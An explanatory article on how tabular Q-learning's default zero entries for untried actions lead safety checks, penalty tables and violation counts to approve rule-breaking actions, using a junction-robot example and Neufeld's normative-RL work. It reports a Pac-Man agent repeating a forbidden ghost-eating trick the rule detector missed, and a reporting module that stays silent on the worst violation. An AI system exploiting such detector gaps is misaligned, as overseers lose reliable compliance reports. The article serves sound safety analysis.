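# Untried actions in tabular Q-learning and the safety checks that approve them by default

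## Q-tables, visit counts and violation counts

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. In its simplest form, tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps a Q-table with one entry for each action in each situation. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow.

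A table entry must hold a number before the agent has tried the action, and the programmer usually sets it to zero. This often does no harm when the entries record ordinary rewards. But when they record rule violations and other software reads them to decide whether an action is safe, zero is the best possible score, so an action nobody has tried can get a perfect score.

### States, actions and the discount factor

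The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The table keeps one entry for each state-action pair, which is a state together with one action available in it. A pair that never occurs in the agent's data is called untried, or unvisited.

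For example, a robot in a building can be in one of two states, corridor K or junction J. In K it can "stop", which ends the episode (one run from start to finish), or go "forward" to J. At J it can go "left", "right" or "through", each of which ends the episode. This gives five state-action pairs.

Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the value used for the robot throughout, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The agent aims to maximize the expected total of these discounted rewards. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state.

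The true Q-value of a state-action pair is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that had all the true Q-values could act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the largest value in each state. Watkins and Dayan (1992) explain in *Q-Learning* that this makes the values worth learning, and that the agent can learn them without first building a model of its environment.

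### The update rule

The agent learns from one step at a time. It observes the state s, performs an action a, receives a reward r and observes the next state s′. Then it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in the second bracket is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best entry of the next state. If the action ended the episode, the target is r alone. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

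Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for "left", 2 for "right" and 0 for "forward". Every entry starts at 0, and α is 0.5. In two earlier episodes, the robot started at J and went left once and right once. Those steps raised the entry for "left" to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the entry for "right" to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now the robot starts in K and goes forward to J. The reward is 0 and the best entry at J is 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the new entry for "forward" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

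The robot earned nothing on that step. The whole 0.45 came from another entry in the table, which was only halfway to its true value of 2. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It works well here with repetition, and the value of "forward" rises towards its true task value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. But an error at J would spread back to K in the same way.

Watkins and Dayan's update rule also specifies that every entry except the one for the pair just tried keeps its value. Summaries tend to omit this second line. They take the initial entries as given, and their proof that the table converges to the true values holds only if the agent keeps trying every pair indefinitely. The proof also requires a lookup table, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. Large applications nevertheless replace the table with a neural network,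 but small worlds are still common in research on agents that learn to follow norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that existing approaches mostly suit modest state spaces.

### Choosing actions, and learning from someone else's data

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest entry, choosing at random among ties. It can permanently miss a good action because the first try went badly or because it never tried the action. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks at random from all the available actions with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. At junction J, with ε = 0.1, the greedy action has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 93%, and each of the other two has about 3%.

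The maximum in the update rule is the highest entry for the next state, whichever action an ε-greedy agent then takes. Singh and colleagues class Q-learning as an off-policy algorithm because it can update its estimates from hypothetical actions that the agent did not execute. The agent can therefore learn the values of one policy from data gathered by another, such as an older controller or a human using a joystick.

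Watkins and Dayan also note that one step need not end in the state where the next begins. A training log can therefore be a collection of separate records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the learner can process them in any order, as often as the programmer likes. However, according to Watkins and Dayan, an agent that replays its old records without limit ends up with the optimal actions for the sample it observed, not for the environment itself. More passes over a log let the agent learn more from the existing records, but they add no record of an action that the log leaves out.

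### The penalty table and the two counts

A single table of task rewards does not record whether an action breaks a norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) adds a second reward signal based on compliance with norms. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formal rules, uses the norms in force and the agent's current state to check whether the action breaks any norm. The agent receives a punishment if it does and nothing otherwise.

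In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) sets the punishment at −1 and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to it in a separate penalty table. The reward in this table is −1 for an action that breaks at least one rule and 0 for any other, so the maximum true value is 0, as Neufeld notes in a footnote. The minimum is −1/(1−γ), or −10 for γ = 0.9, which is the value for an agent that breaks a rule on every step forever. Any other negative number would work as well as −1, because multiplying every penalty by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number and doesn't change how the policies rank.

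The penalty table doesn't record how many rules an action breaks, so an action that breaks three gets the same −1 as an action that breaks one. Neufeld shows the problem with a game in which a merchant carries goods across a map to a market. One rule forbids the merchant to enter dangerous areas. Another requires it to negotiate if bandits attack it there, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area, so it breaks the first rule whatever it does. Fighting the bandits breaks the second rule as well, but fighting and unloading both get −1. Because the penalties were tied, the trained merchant chose the action with the higher task reward, which was to fight.

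Neufeld's answer is the violation count, VC(s,a), the number of rule violations recorded for one try of a state-action pair. The theorem prover supplies it by counting the obligations that have not been shown to be met. Fighting breaks both the rule about negotiating and the rule about dangerous areas, so it has the higher count, and when the counts were used to break the tie, the merchant unloaded. Repeated tries don't add to the count, so an action that breaks two rules still has a count of 2 after a hundred tries. VC covers only the present step, whereas the penalty table also accounts for what comes afterwards.

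In the ordinary version, the agent updates VC whenever it updates the penalty table, so a pair gets its count when the agent first tries it. Neufeld also offers a shortcut that fills in all the counts before training by running the theorem prover on every combination of an action with the state labels used in the rules. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant. The rules must already be written in a form the prover can use, so a robot that learns about violations only from a log, like the one at the junction, cannot use the shortcut.

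The visit count, n(s,a), starts at 0 for each state-action pair, and the agent adds 1 each time it tries the pair or, when it learns from a log, for each record of the pair. Programmers often use the count to set the learning rate, for instance α = 1/n(s,a), so that later tries change the pair's entry less than early ones. It is the only one of these tables that records how much evidence supports an entry, and n(s,a) = 0 means that the pair is untried. Neufeld's merchant keeps a task table, a penalty table and violation counts, but no visit counts.

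### The robot at the junction

The robot's world in full, with γ = 0.9, looks like this:

| State | Action | What follows | Rules broken | Task reward | Penalty | In the training log | True penalty value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | stop | episode ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| K | forward | junction J | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | −0.9 |
| J | left | episode ends | 1 | 1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| J | right | episode ends | 2 | 2 | −1 | yes | −1 |
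| J | through | episode ends | 3 | 0 | −1 | never | −1 |

Each action at J breaks at least one rule and ends the episode, so its true penalty value is −1. "Stop" breaks no rule and leads to no later violation, so its value is 0. "Forward" also breaks no rule, and its violation count is 0, but it takes the robot to J, where every action is a violation, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

A robot that knew the true values and put the rules first would stop in the corridor. If it were already at J, the penalties would tie, and the robot would choose "left" based on the violation counts. "Through" is the worst action in the building by any measure, since it breaks the most rules and earns nothing. It is also the one action missing from the training log, so n(J, through) = 0 and its other entries still hold the initial values the programmer set.

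### Penalties, costs and probabilities of failure

All penalties here are at most 0, so a careful agent looks for the maximum. Other authors reverse the sign. Tsitsiklis (1994), for example, describes Q-learning in terms of positive costs per stage, so the agent looks for the minimum and the "max" in the update rule becomes a "min". Neufeld uses both signs, and defines an expected non-compliance count alongside the penalty table. This is the expected number of steps on which a policy will break at least one rule, with later steps discounted. For any policy, it equals the penalty value with the minus sign removed. It is a forecast over a whole run, unlike VC, which counts the rules broken in a single step.

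A third group of authors uses the probability of failure, which equals the penalty value without its minus sign if γ is 1 and the first violation ends the episode.

| Notation | The agent looks for | Best possible value | True value of "stop" | True value of "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | the maximum | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Costs, or expected non-compliance | the minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
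| Probability of failure, undiscounted | the minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best value is 0 in every row, whichever notation is used, and 0 is also the value programmers usually initialize a table with.

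## What Q-learning stores for an action it never tries

Each update changes only the entry for the state-action pair in the current record. The training log has no record of "through" at junction J, so the entry for that action at J keeps its initial value however long the program runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a table treats every state-action pair as independent, and that two states are unrelated unless they have the same index. An agent using such a table cannot generalize, so it has to visit almost everything it needs to know about. A hundred logged violations for "left" and a hundred for "right" therefore don't change the entry for the third action at the same junction.

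After training, the penalty table holds a 0 for both "stop" and "through". The robot tried "stop" and no violation followed, so its 0 is a measured zero. The 0 for "through" is a default zero, the initial value that the program never updated because the robot never tried that action. Software that reads only the table cannot distinguish the two.

The worst actions are often the ones most likely to be missing from a log of careful driving, because a human operator who knows that "through" is forbidden will never steer the robot that way. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) want an agent to learn without visiting unsafe states at all. They note that its Q-function then contains no explicit signal about the unsafe transitions it never observed. Their method compensates by keeping the learned values close to the policy that gathered the data.

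### The altered process

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) derives exactly what Q-learning converges to when it learns from a fixed dataset, called a batch. The paper constructs a second decision process, M_B, from the batch B and the table's initial values. M_B has the same states and actions as the real process, plus a terminal state, s_init.

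For a pair that occurs in the batch, the probability of each next state in M_B is the share of the pair's records that ended there:

p_B(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / Σ N(s,a,s̃)

Here N(s,a,s′) is the number of records in which action a led from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states s̃. A pair with no records goes to s_init with probability 1, and the reward for that move is the initial value of Q(s,a). They prove that Q-learning on samples from the batch converges to the optimal values of M_B, a world in which each untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value the programmer chose.

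The proof applies the standard convergence result for Q-learning to M_B. That result requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and infinitely many updates of every state-action pair. The learning rates must also have an infinite sum, so that the updates can overcome any starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out.

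A program that keeps drawing records uniformly from the batch draws each one infinitely often, so it updates every recorded pair infinitely often, with next states in the proportions p_B. The untried pairs get no updates, but they don't need the ones the conditions require, because an untried pair's value in M_B is exactly its initial value, which the table has held from the start.

The robot's building is deterministic, so a constant learning rate such as 0.1 also converges there. With every entry started at 0, the two processes compare as follows:

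| Pair | In the building | In the altered process | True penalty value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, stop | ends, pays 0 | the same | 0 | 0 |
| K, forward | leads to J, pays 0 | the same | −0.9 | 0 |
| J, left | ends, pays −1 | the same | −1 | −1 |
| J, right | ends, pays −1 | the same | −1 | −1 |
| J, through | ends, pays −1 | ends, pays 0 | −1 | 0 |

The processes differ in one row, but the robot ends up with two wrong values, one of them for an action it has tried.

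The initial values of the recorded pairs do not appear in M_B, so they have no influence in the limit. The initial value of an untried pair, however, acts in M_B as a reward from the real building would. If the programmer had started every entry at −0.5, the same log would have produced −0.5 for "through" and 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 for "forward". Checking whether training has settled does not help, because the updates shrink to nothing in either case. The table does converge, but to the values of a building other than the real one.

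The theorem describes the limit of endless training. In their convergence proof, Watkins and Dayan use an older construction, which they present as a card game, to describe a table after a finite number of updates. They write each step the agent has taken on a card and stack the cards in order, with the latest on top. The bottom card holds the table's initial values.

To play an action in some state, the player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate the agent used on the step recorded on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value for that state and action, and the game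 ends.

Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-table after any number of steps holds exactly the optimal values of this game. The deck has no card matching "through", so the player always falls to the bottom and collects 0. For a pair with n cards and a constant learning rate α, the player reaches the bottom only if all n tosses come up tails, which happens with probability (1−α)^n.

### How slowly the initial value fades

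That probability is also the weight of the initial value in the entry. Each update multiplies the old entry by 1−α, so after n updates a fraction (1−α)^n of the initial value remains. If the action ends the episode and breaks a rule every time, the target is always −1. The entry after n updates is then

Q_n = (1−α)^n Q_0 − (1 − (1−α)^n)

With Q_0 = 0 and α = 0.1 this comes to −(1 − 0.9^n).

A safety check is any rule that reads learned values or counts and approves or rejects an action. Suppose a check approves every action whose penalty value is above −0.5, and the robot learns about "left", which breaks a rule on every try:

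| Violations so far, in as many tries | Weight of the initial value | Entry | Check at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approves |
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.100 | approves |
| 3 | 0.729 | −0.271 | approves |
| 6 | 0.531 | −0.469 | approves |
| 7 | 0.478 | −0.522 | rejects |
| 22 | 0.098 | −0.902 | rejects |
| 44 | 0.010 | −0.990 | rejects |

The check approves the action even after six tries that all ended in violations, because the programmer's initial value of zero still has more than half the weight in the entry. With α = 0.01, the check would approve "left" after 68 violations in a row. A more lenient check that approves anything above −0.9 would approve it after 21 violations at α = 0.1.

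This part of the problem is fairly easy to fix. A check that approves only values above −0.05 rejects "left" after one violation. With the learning rate α = 1/n(s,a), the first update has α = 1 and completely replaces the initial value.

Replaying the log also reduces the initial value's weight, because the exponent in the formula is the number of updates, not the number of records. Processing six records ten times gives sixty updates, which lowers the weight to about 0.002.

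None of these measures helps with "through". It has had no updates, so its initial value keeps a weight of (1−α)^0 = 1 whatever the learning rate or number of replays. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because 0 is the highest value a penalty can have, and a check that rejected 0 would reject every action in the building, including "stop".

### How the initial value spreads backwards

The wrong value for "forward" has a different cause from the slow start of "left", and more tries don't cure it. Suppose the log holds 1,000 records of "forward", and enough records of "left" and "right" to bring both of those entries to −1. Each record of "forward" then gives the target

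0 + 0.9 × max(−1, −1, 0) = 0

The third number in the bracket, the default 0 for "through", is the largest, so the update moves the entry for "forward" towards 0. That entry started at 0 and stays there, although its true value is −0.9. A million records of "forward" would give the same result.

The 1,000 records are good evidence that "forward" itself breaks no rule and that it leads to J. They contain nothing about what the robot can do at J, which also affects the long-run value. A high visit count for a pair therefore does not guarantee that the estimate of its long-run value is accurate. The 0 for "forward" counts as a measured zero under the definition used so far, because the robot tried the action and saw no violation. But the robot measured only one step, and the entry is an estimate of everything that follows.

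Fujimoto and colleagues give a formula that separates these two parts. They define the error of a learned value, for a given policy π, as the true value minus the value computed from the batch. If the policy names one action in each state, the formula is

ε(s,a) = Σ [p_M(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] × [r + γ Q_B(s′,π(s′))] + γ Σ p_M(s′|s,a) ε(s′,π(s′))

Both sums run over the next states s′. The first compares the real transition probabilities, p_M, with those in the altered process, so it is the error that arises at the pair itself. The second is the error from the states that follow, multiplied by the discount factor.

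Under the policy that goes forward and then through, the real process ends the episode at (J, through) with −1 and the altered one ends it with 0, so the first sum is −1. Nothing is inherited because the episode is over, so the error is −1. At (K, forward), both processes lead to J with certainty, so the first sum is 0 and the inherited part is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. All of the error in the value of "forward" therefore comes from the action "through" at J.

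The inherited error can spread many steps back from the untried action. If there are nine more cells between K and J, each with a single action that leads to the next cell and breaks no rule, the true value of "forward" at K is −0.9^10, or about −0.35, because the violation at J is ten steps away. The learned value is still 0, the best possible score, and so is the learned value of the action in each of the nine added cells, even though all ten actions have been tried many times. Discounting only makes the error smaller with distance from J.

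A single untried action is enough to keep a state's maximum at 0. Every target in the penalty table is the sum of two numbers that are at most 0, so no entry that started at 0 can rise above it. An untried action keeps its default zero, so it always has the highest entry in its state or ties for it. If J had forty more actions and the log showed a violation for every one of them, the maximum would still be 0. The agent therefore values any state with an untried action as though it could avoid violations forever from that state.

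The task table has the same blank at "through", but it does no harm there. The entries at J approach 1, 2 and 0, so the maximum is 2 and "forward" correctly gets 1.8. The default zero spreads when it exceeds the measured entries, as it does in the other table because all of the measured entries there are penalties.

For the same reason, extra data help only if they include the missing state-action pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, a policy's value can be computed without error, whatever the rewards are, if and only if every pair the policy uses occurs in the batch. One record of each pair is enough, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. Another thousand records of "forward" would not change its entry, but one record of "through", replayed until its own entry reached −1, would bring the entry for "forward" to −0.9.

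### Sampling noise and the maximum over noisy values

Fujimoto and colleagues call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. It arises when an update relies on the value of an action that is rare or absent in the data. They trace it to several related causes. One is the complete absence of a state-action pair from the data. Another is ordinary sampling noise, because a finite number of records gives the wrong proportions of next states when the world is random. The distinction matters because removing each of these two causes requires different data.

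Suppose an action ends the episode and breaks a rule on half of its tries, so that its true penalty value is −0.5. An agent that averages its records will typically be off, in either direction, by about 0.25 after 4 tries, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000. The robot's building has no randomness, so sampling noise can't explain why the value of "forward" is off by 0.9.

The maximum in the update rule also adds an upward bias. Suppose two such actions each have a true value of −0.5, and the agent tries each once. Each entry is then 0 or −1 with equal probability. The maximum is −1 only if both tries ended in a violation, which happens one time in four, so it averages −0.25. Each entry is right on average, but the maximum is 0.25 too high because it tends to come from whichever action was lucky. With 100 tries of each action, the bias falls to about 0.03.

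Programmers often correct this bias by keeping two tables that learn from separate samples. They use one table to choose the best action and the other to supply its value, so an action whose value is too high by chance in the first table gets a fair value from the second. The method fails for "through" because its 0 is a starting value, not a result of sampling. Neither table ever updates that 0, so the program chooses "through" from the first table and gets a value of 0 from the second.

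The errors can still compound. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error need not be positive, but that taking the maximum can turn it into persistent overestimation, because the maximum selects values that are too high. In a penalty table initialised to 0, a default zero is either right or too favourable, so no errors in the other direction offset it.

They add that an agent which can still act in the world may even benefit from overestimating an action it has never tried, because it will then try the action and the new data will correct the estimate. An agent learning from a fixed log can't collect new data, so for that setting they propose a version of Q-learning that takes the maximum only over actions in the log.

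*Beyond Optimism* (2024) offers some experimental evidence that starting values affect what an agent learns. Its tabular experiments include worlds where the agent cannot always observe its reward. The paper's proposed method did better when every entry started at −10 than when entries started high, and its explanation is that high starting values can make overestimation more prominent. On the same tasks, four other algorithms did significantly worse with the −10 start, mostly because they settled too early for small rewards.

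### When a neural network replaces the table

A neural network computes every value from a shared set of weights, so an update for "left" at J also shifts its value for "through". A table would keep the initial value for an unseen pair, but the network extrapolates a value from the pairs it learned from, and the result depends on how similarly it treats those pairs and the unseen one.

This may be an improvement. If the network represents the three actions at J in similar ways, the violations for "left" and "right" could lower the value of "through" towards −1. But this isn't guaranteed, and Fujimoto and colleagues warn that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough data nearby. A network with an unrestricted output can also give an unseen action a penalty value of 3, which no real action could have, whereas a penalty table that starts at 0 can never exceed 0.

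Their experiments show how much damage this can do. They used a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, and DDPG, a deep relative of Q-learning for continuous actions such as joint forces. One DDPG agent acted in the simulation and gathered the data, and a second learned from those data without ever acting. The researchers repeated this with three kinds of batch:

| Batch | How the first agent gathered it | Result for the second agent |
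|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | a million training steps with a lot of random noise added, for wide coverage | unstable values, poor performance |
| Concurrent | a million training steps with less noise, while the second agent trained on the same records | a large gap behind the first agent in every trial |
| Imitation | a million steps by an agent that was already an expert | rapidly diverging values, failure to learn |

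The concurrent batch is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, and the only difference was that the first agent chose the actions. That agent kept seeing the results of acting on its own overestimates, and its values stayed stable. The imitation batch contained only expert behaviour, and the second agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, whose values it had overestimated by extrapolation.

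The problem is worse with continuous actions, since no dataset can contain all of them, but it also occurs when the agent chooses from a short list. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested deep methods of the time on several Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. Most did worse than the policy that gathered the data, and the best-performing methods also had the most stable value estimates.

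## How a violation count of zero approves an untried action

A safety check that reads violation counts can consist of a single comparison. The robot at junction J proposes to go "through", the program looks up VC(J, through), finds a 0 and approves. The approval is justified only if this argument is sound:

1. The count for the pair is zero.
2. So the table records no violation for the pair.
3. So the action breaks no rule in that state.
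4. So the action complies with the norms, and the robot may take it.

### Testing the argument

An untried action has a violation count of zero if every entry starts at zero and only a recorded violation can raise it. This applies to both "through" and "stop".

The log contains no violations for "through" because it has no record of that action, so it doesn't follow that taking the action would cause no violation.

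For an action the robot has tried, whether a count of zero is good evidence of safety depends on how the program detects violations. In the 2024 paper, the theorem prover uses the labels of the present state and the chosen action, so a given pair always gets the same count and one try is enough. A program that checks the outcome instead may need many tries. If an action breaks a rule one time in five, the chance of ten tries without a violation is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

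The detector can also miss a violation. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a case from a small version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can eat a ghost for a while after swallowing a power pellet, but one of the rules forbade this. If Pac-Man and the ghost entered the pellet's cell on the same step, the game made the ghost edible and let Pac-Man eat it immediately. The program that enforced the rule reported no violation, and the agent learned to repeat the action because it raised the score. A count based on those reports would have been zero for this action, even though the agent had tried it many times and it broke the rule.

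The last inference, from "breaks no rule" to "may take it", holds by definition if compliance concerns only the present step. But "forward" also has a true count of 0, and it takes the robot to J, where every action breaks a rule. Neufeld gives a similar example of a self-driving car that enters a one-way street leading to a private road. Entering the street breaks no rule, but the car must then either use the private road or reverse illegally.

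### Measured, default and derived zeros

A violation count of zero can be derived, as well as measured or set by default. A program derives it by applying the rules to a state and an action, without the robot having to try the action. For example, the theorem prover can work out that "stop" breaks no rule before the robot has moved.

| Kind of zero | How it gets into the table | What it establishes |
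|---|---|---|
| Measured | the agent tried the action and the detector found no violation | no detected violation in the tries so far |
| Derived | a program applied the rules to the state and the action | no violation under the rules as written |
| Default | the programmer set it before training | nothing about the action |

A derived zero can still be wrong if the rules omit something or the labels describe the state badly. The Pac-Man trick would also get a derived count of zero if the labels didn't show that the ghost was about to enter the cell. But someone can inspect and correct the rules and labels behind a derived zero, which isn't possible with a default zero.

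### The closed-world assumption

Inferring "no violation" from "no violation recorded" requires assuming that the record contains every violation. Logicians and database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, a term Raymond Reiter introduced in 1978. Under it, any statement that a database neither contains nor implies is treated as false.

If a railway timetable lists no train at 3:15, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one, because the railway company lists all its trains. The same reasoning doesn't work for a training log, which lists only what the operator happened to do. Treating a violation count of zero as evidence of safety assumes that every state-action pair that breaks a rule has a positive entry. This assumption is false at J, where "through" breaks three rules but has an entry of 0.

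Neufeld's theorem prover also makes closed-world assumptions, but they are safer. For example, if a state doesn't have the label "attacked", the prover receives "not attacked" as a fact. This is reasonable because the labels are supposed to describe every state completely.

The other concerns violations, which the prover reports when it can derive an obligation but cannot derive that the agent has met it. If the merchant ought to negotiate and nothing it does counts as negotiating, the merchant has broken the rule. A missing proof therefore counts against the action, unlike a missing record in the stored table, which counts in its favour.

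This definition of a violation replaced an earlier one, under which an action complied unless the prover could show that it was forbidden. Neufeld found that the earlier definition couldn't handle an obligation that can be met in more than one way. Suppose both unloading goods and singing count as negotiating. The old method had to turn the duty to negotiate into duties to perform those particular actions. But the merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each duty made the other action forbidden. Under the new definition, the prover only has to show that the merchant negotiated, and either action is enough.

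### Weak and strong permission

Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, distinguishes two senses of "permitted". An action is weakly permitted if no prohibition of it can be found. It is strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it, and such a norm can override a prohibition.

Neufeld's system can express both weak and strong permission. Weak permission means that the prover has searched exhaustively for a prohibition and failed to derive one. Strong permission is a separate rule that stops a prohibition from taking effect.

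In one of the dissertation's experiments, a Pac-Man agent trained under a duty of benevolence, which ruled out eating the ghost, still ate 0.142 ghosts per game on average. When Neufeld added a strong permission that explicitly allowed eating the blue ghost, the average rose to 0.851, the same as for an agent with no norms.

In a table of violation counts, an explicitly permitted action gets a 0, and so does an action that no rule mentions. An entry that is 0 only by default looks the same, but it doesn't establish even weak permission, which requires a search for a prohibition. No program has done that search for "through".

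### A Pac-Man agent that trained only on permitted actions

The dissertation also contains an experiment in which default zeros seem to have caused violations. Neufeld's normative supervisor, a program built around the theorem prover, removes non-compliant actions from the agent's options whenever a compliant one exists. The supervisor was active during training, so the agent practised only permitted actions, which was meant to teach it to play well within the rules.

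Neufeld then tested the trained agent with and without the supervisor, and repeated the experiment with an added rule that kept Pac-Man out of the power pellet's cell:

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no norms | off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| permitted actions only | off | 54.8% | 223.44 | 0.478 |
| permitted actions only | on | 80.5% | 417.41 | 0.138 |
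| permitted actions only, extra rule | off | 58.3% | 226.16 | 0.302 |
| permitted actions only, extra rule | on | 81.2% | 400.60 | 0.0 |

Without the supervisor, the agent ate about 48 ghosts per hundred games, although it had practised only permitted actions. Neufeld attributes this to the Q-values of the forbidden state-action pairs, which stayed at zero because the agent never visited those pairs in training. In any state where no permitted action had a value above zero, the forbidden actions had the highest values or tied for them, so the agent could choose them.

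This is an explanation after the fact, and the experiment didn't test it by varying the initial values. It also concerns the task table, which records game rewards, but the mechanism is the same as in the robot's penalty table. A supervisor that removes forbidden actions during training leaves the same gaps in the data as a careful human operator does.

The 0.138 ghosts per game with the supervisor on have a different cause, the power pellet trick. The extra rule closed that loophole and reduced the figure to zero. It couldn't lower the unsupervised agent's average, which was still 0.302.

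### Neufeld's violation-counting agent

The agent in the 2024 paper uses its three tables in a fixed order. In each state, it first keeps only the actions with the highest penalty value, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest violation count. From the remaining actions it takes the one with the highest task value, breaking ties at random.

Penalties come before violation counts because they cover future steps as well as the present one. Neufeld proves that an agent that always takes an action with the highest true penalty value minimizes its expected number of violations. An agent that put the counts first might comply now but have to commit more violations later.

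A larger merchant map with four dangerous areas illustrates the point. The merchant must pass through the first area. It can then enter the second, after which it need not commit any more violations, or go around the second and be forced through two more. The trained merchant chooses to enter the second area.

Neufeld's proofs treat VC as a mathematical function, so VC(J, through) = 3 whether or not the agent has tried that action. But the program reads a stored copy of VC, which the agent in the dissertation updates "along the way" during training. Until the agent tries an action, the stored value for that action is whatever the programmer initially set.

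The 2024 paper doesn't give the initial values or discuss untried pairs. Zero is the usual choice, and the dissertation reports zero for the unvisited pairs in the Pac-Man experiment, so the example at J assumes that both tables start at zero. The example applies Neufeld's published rule to a new case and isn't one of Neufeld's results.

### The choice at J

After training on the log, the robot's tables at J contain these values:

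| Action | Stored penalty | Stored count | Stored task value | True penalty | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| right | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| through | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The highest stored penalty value is 0, so the robot keeps only "through" and discards the other two actions. Only one action is left, so the counts and task values no longer affect the choice. The robot goes through, breaks three rules and earns nothing.

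Correcting just one of the two tables wouldn't change this:

| Penalty stored for "through" | Count stored for "through" | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 0 (default) | through |
| 0 (default) | 3 (correct) | through |
| −1 (correct) | 0 (default) | through |
| −1 (correct) | 3 (correct) | left |

If only the penalty is correct, all three actions tie at −1, and the default violation count of zero breaks the tie in favour of "through". If only the count is correct, the robot never compares counts.

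The robot would also choose to walk to J. In the corridor, "stop" has a penalty value, count and task value of 0. "Forward" has a true count of 0, and its stored penalty value is also 0 because the default zero at J has spread back to it. The two actions tie on penalty value and count, so the robot decides on task value, which is 1.8 for "forward". That value is based on turning right at J and earning 2. The robot instead goes through and earns nothing, although it could have stopped in the corridor without breaking any rule.

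### When every tried action breaks a rule

A default zero is less harmful in a state where the robot has already tried a compliant action. Suppose J had a fourth action, "wait", that ended the episode without breaking a rule, and that the log included it. Its penalty value and violation count would both be 0, so it would tie with "through", and the robot would choose between them by task value. It would wait if the reward for waiting were 0.1, go through if it were −0.1, and choose at random if it were 0.

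Without "wait", there is no tie. Every action the robot has tried at J has a negative penalty value, so the robot chooses the untried action, "through", however high the task rewards of the others are. More evidence that "left" and "right" are bad only strengthens this preference.

Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a state where every available action breaks at least one rule, and added the violation counts to handle such states. The counts are rarely needed in a state where the agent has tried a compliant action. They are needed in a deadlock, where an untried action's default count of zero is lower than the count of every tried action.

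The same thing could happen to the merchant. When bandits attack, it can try to escape instead of fighting or unloading, but this often fails and the attack continues. If the merchant had never tried to escape, that action would have a penalty value of 0 and a count of 0, and the merchant would choose it over fighting and unloading, which both carry penalties. But trying to escape breaks the same two rules as fighting, because it is not a negotiation.

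In Neufeld's experiments, the merchant learns by playing, so after it tries the action once and commits a violation, the prover can supply the correct count. The robot stops learning after it trains on its log, so it will choose "through" every time it reaches J.

### Why the reporting module stays silent

A trained agent of this kind uses numbers to choose its actions, and these don't show which norms an action breaks. To make the agent's violations traceable, Neufeld proposes a reporting module. Whenever the agent chooses an action with a violation count above 0, the module restarts the normative supervisor for that state. The supervisor counts the violations for every available action, and the report can include a formal description of the state and the norms that apply.

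This saves computation because the theorem prover runs only when the stored count is above zero. If the robot turns left, the count is 1 and the module writes a report. But if it goes through, the stored count is 0 and the module does nothing, although the prover would have found three violations.

The reports would therefore include the minor violation and omit the worst one, and an engineer who saw no reports from J might wrongly conclude that the robot had behaved well there. Only the prover could correct the stored count, but that count keeps the module from running the prover.

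### The filter computed in advance

Neufeld's shortcut, called a normative filter in the 2024 paper, fills in the violation counts before training. That largely solves this part of the problem, although the shortcut is mainly meant to save time. The prover always gives the same answer for two states with the same labels, so running it at every step repeats a lot of work.

For the merchant, the filter cut training time by about 99.5%. Training for 500 episodes took 732.62 milliseconds with the prover and 3.34 milliseconds with the filter. That saves about 1.46 milliseconds per episode, so after roughly 330 episodes the filter has saved the 484 milliseconds needed to build it.

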